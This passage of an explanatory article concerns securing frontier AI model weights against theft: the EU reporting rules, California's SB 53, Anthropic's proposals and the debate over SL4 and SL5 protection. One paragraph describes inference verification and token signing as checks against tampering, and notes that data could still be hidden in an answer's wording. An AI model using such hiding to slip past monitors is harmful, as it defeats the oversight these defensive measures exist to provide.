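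The code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. This should make it harder for signatories to conceal a theft they know about, but they may still fail to notice one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. They must follow it and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how strong the protection has to be, so developers can make compliance easier by promising less. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But as enacted, the law counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.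 A spy agency could therefore steal a model and use it quietly without the developer having to report the theft.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter definition for federal law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This is the better rule for weights, because the harm from a theft may come years later and be impossible to trace back to it. The proposal isn't binding on anyone.

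### Should developers aim for SL4 or SL5?

Governments are among the most likely thieves, and SL3 isn't designed to stop them. Rosen says the current level is well below what a company needs to defend itself against a country such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also thinks their spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks.

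Model theft has become more dangerous as models have become more capable. On 2 December, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems, according to Faisal. A thief who obtained the models might be able to repeat those discoveries. A thief with the research notes wouldn't need the models, and the notes are small enough to get past a limit on outgoing traffic.

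Opponents of an immediate move to SL4 can argue that today's main danger doesn't require it. The Anthropic employee in the dispute over cloud partners was chiefly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups using current models, and thought stopping most opportunistic thieves would be enough. The argument is fair for biological weapons, since a capable state doesn't need a stolen model to make known ones. It is weaker for hacking, because spy agencies already have targets and staff, and a leading model could let them attack far more targets at once.

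The most common objection to better protection is that it could slow development. Rosen says this could happen because companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can access. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to find out how much those practices would reduce productivity. It hasn't published a figure, and it put off work on the matching physical security. But it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon, which suggests that its doubts had eased.

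Anthropic's other long-term security project produced a working prototype of inference verification on its live service. The prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. By October, Anthropic was also signing all its internal token traffic to detect tampering, and this had already caught one very rare, harmless error. Both are progress towards detecting a compromised server. But confirming which weights produced an answer isn't enough to confirm that nobody hid data in its wording. For that, the verifier also has to check each choice of token.

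RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and said that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Rosen also argues for government help, including access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A company can buy better locks and hire guards, but it can't easily learn which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised. Government help has drawbacks too, because agencies that help secure a model may also want to use it or influence who else can.

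A few people question whether strong security is desirable. If rivals can steal a model, a company may be less willing to spend $100 billion training it, which could slow the race between developers. Theft would also let other countries inspect a model that its developer was keeping secret. But even the person who made this argument in the dispute over cloud partners called theft a terrible substitute for proper auditing. A thief need not share what it learns, and theft could speed up the race by giving a lagging country a frontier model almost for free.

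Developers can protect some models more strongly than others. SL4 would be very hard to achieve in every data centre that runs a public model, but a more capable model that only the developer's own researchers use can stay on a few machines in one or two buildings. Starting with such models would protect the most valuable weights first and interfere less with the public service. The burden would fall mainly on research, where companies competing to build the next model are least willing to slow down.

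An agreement between developers could reduce that pressure. Under Anthropic's industry recommendations, companies that accept a credible, enforced safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights and could concentrate on attackers outside the regime. If those attackers included the most capable states, however, the companies would still need roughly SL4.
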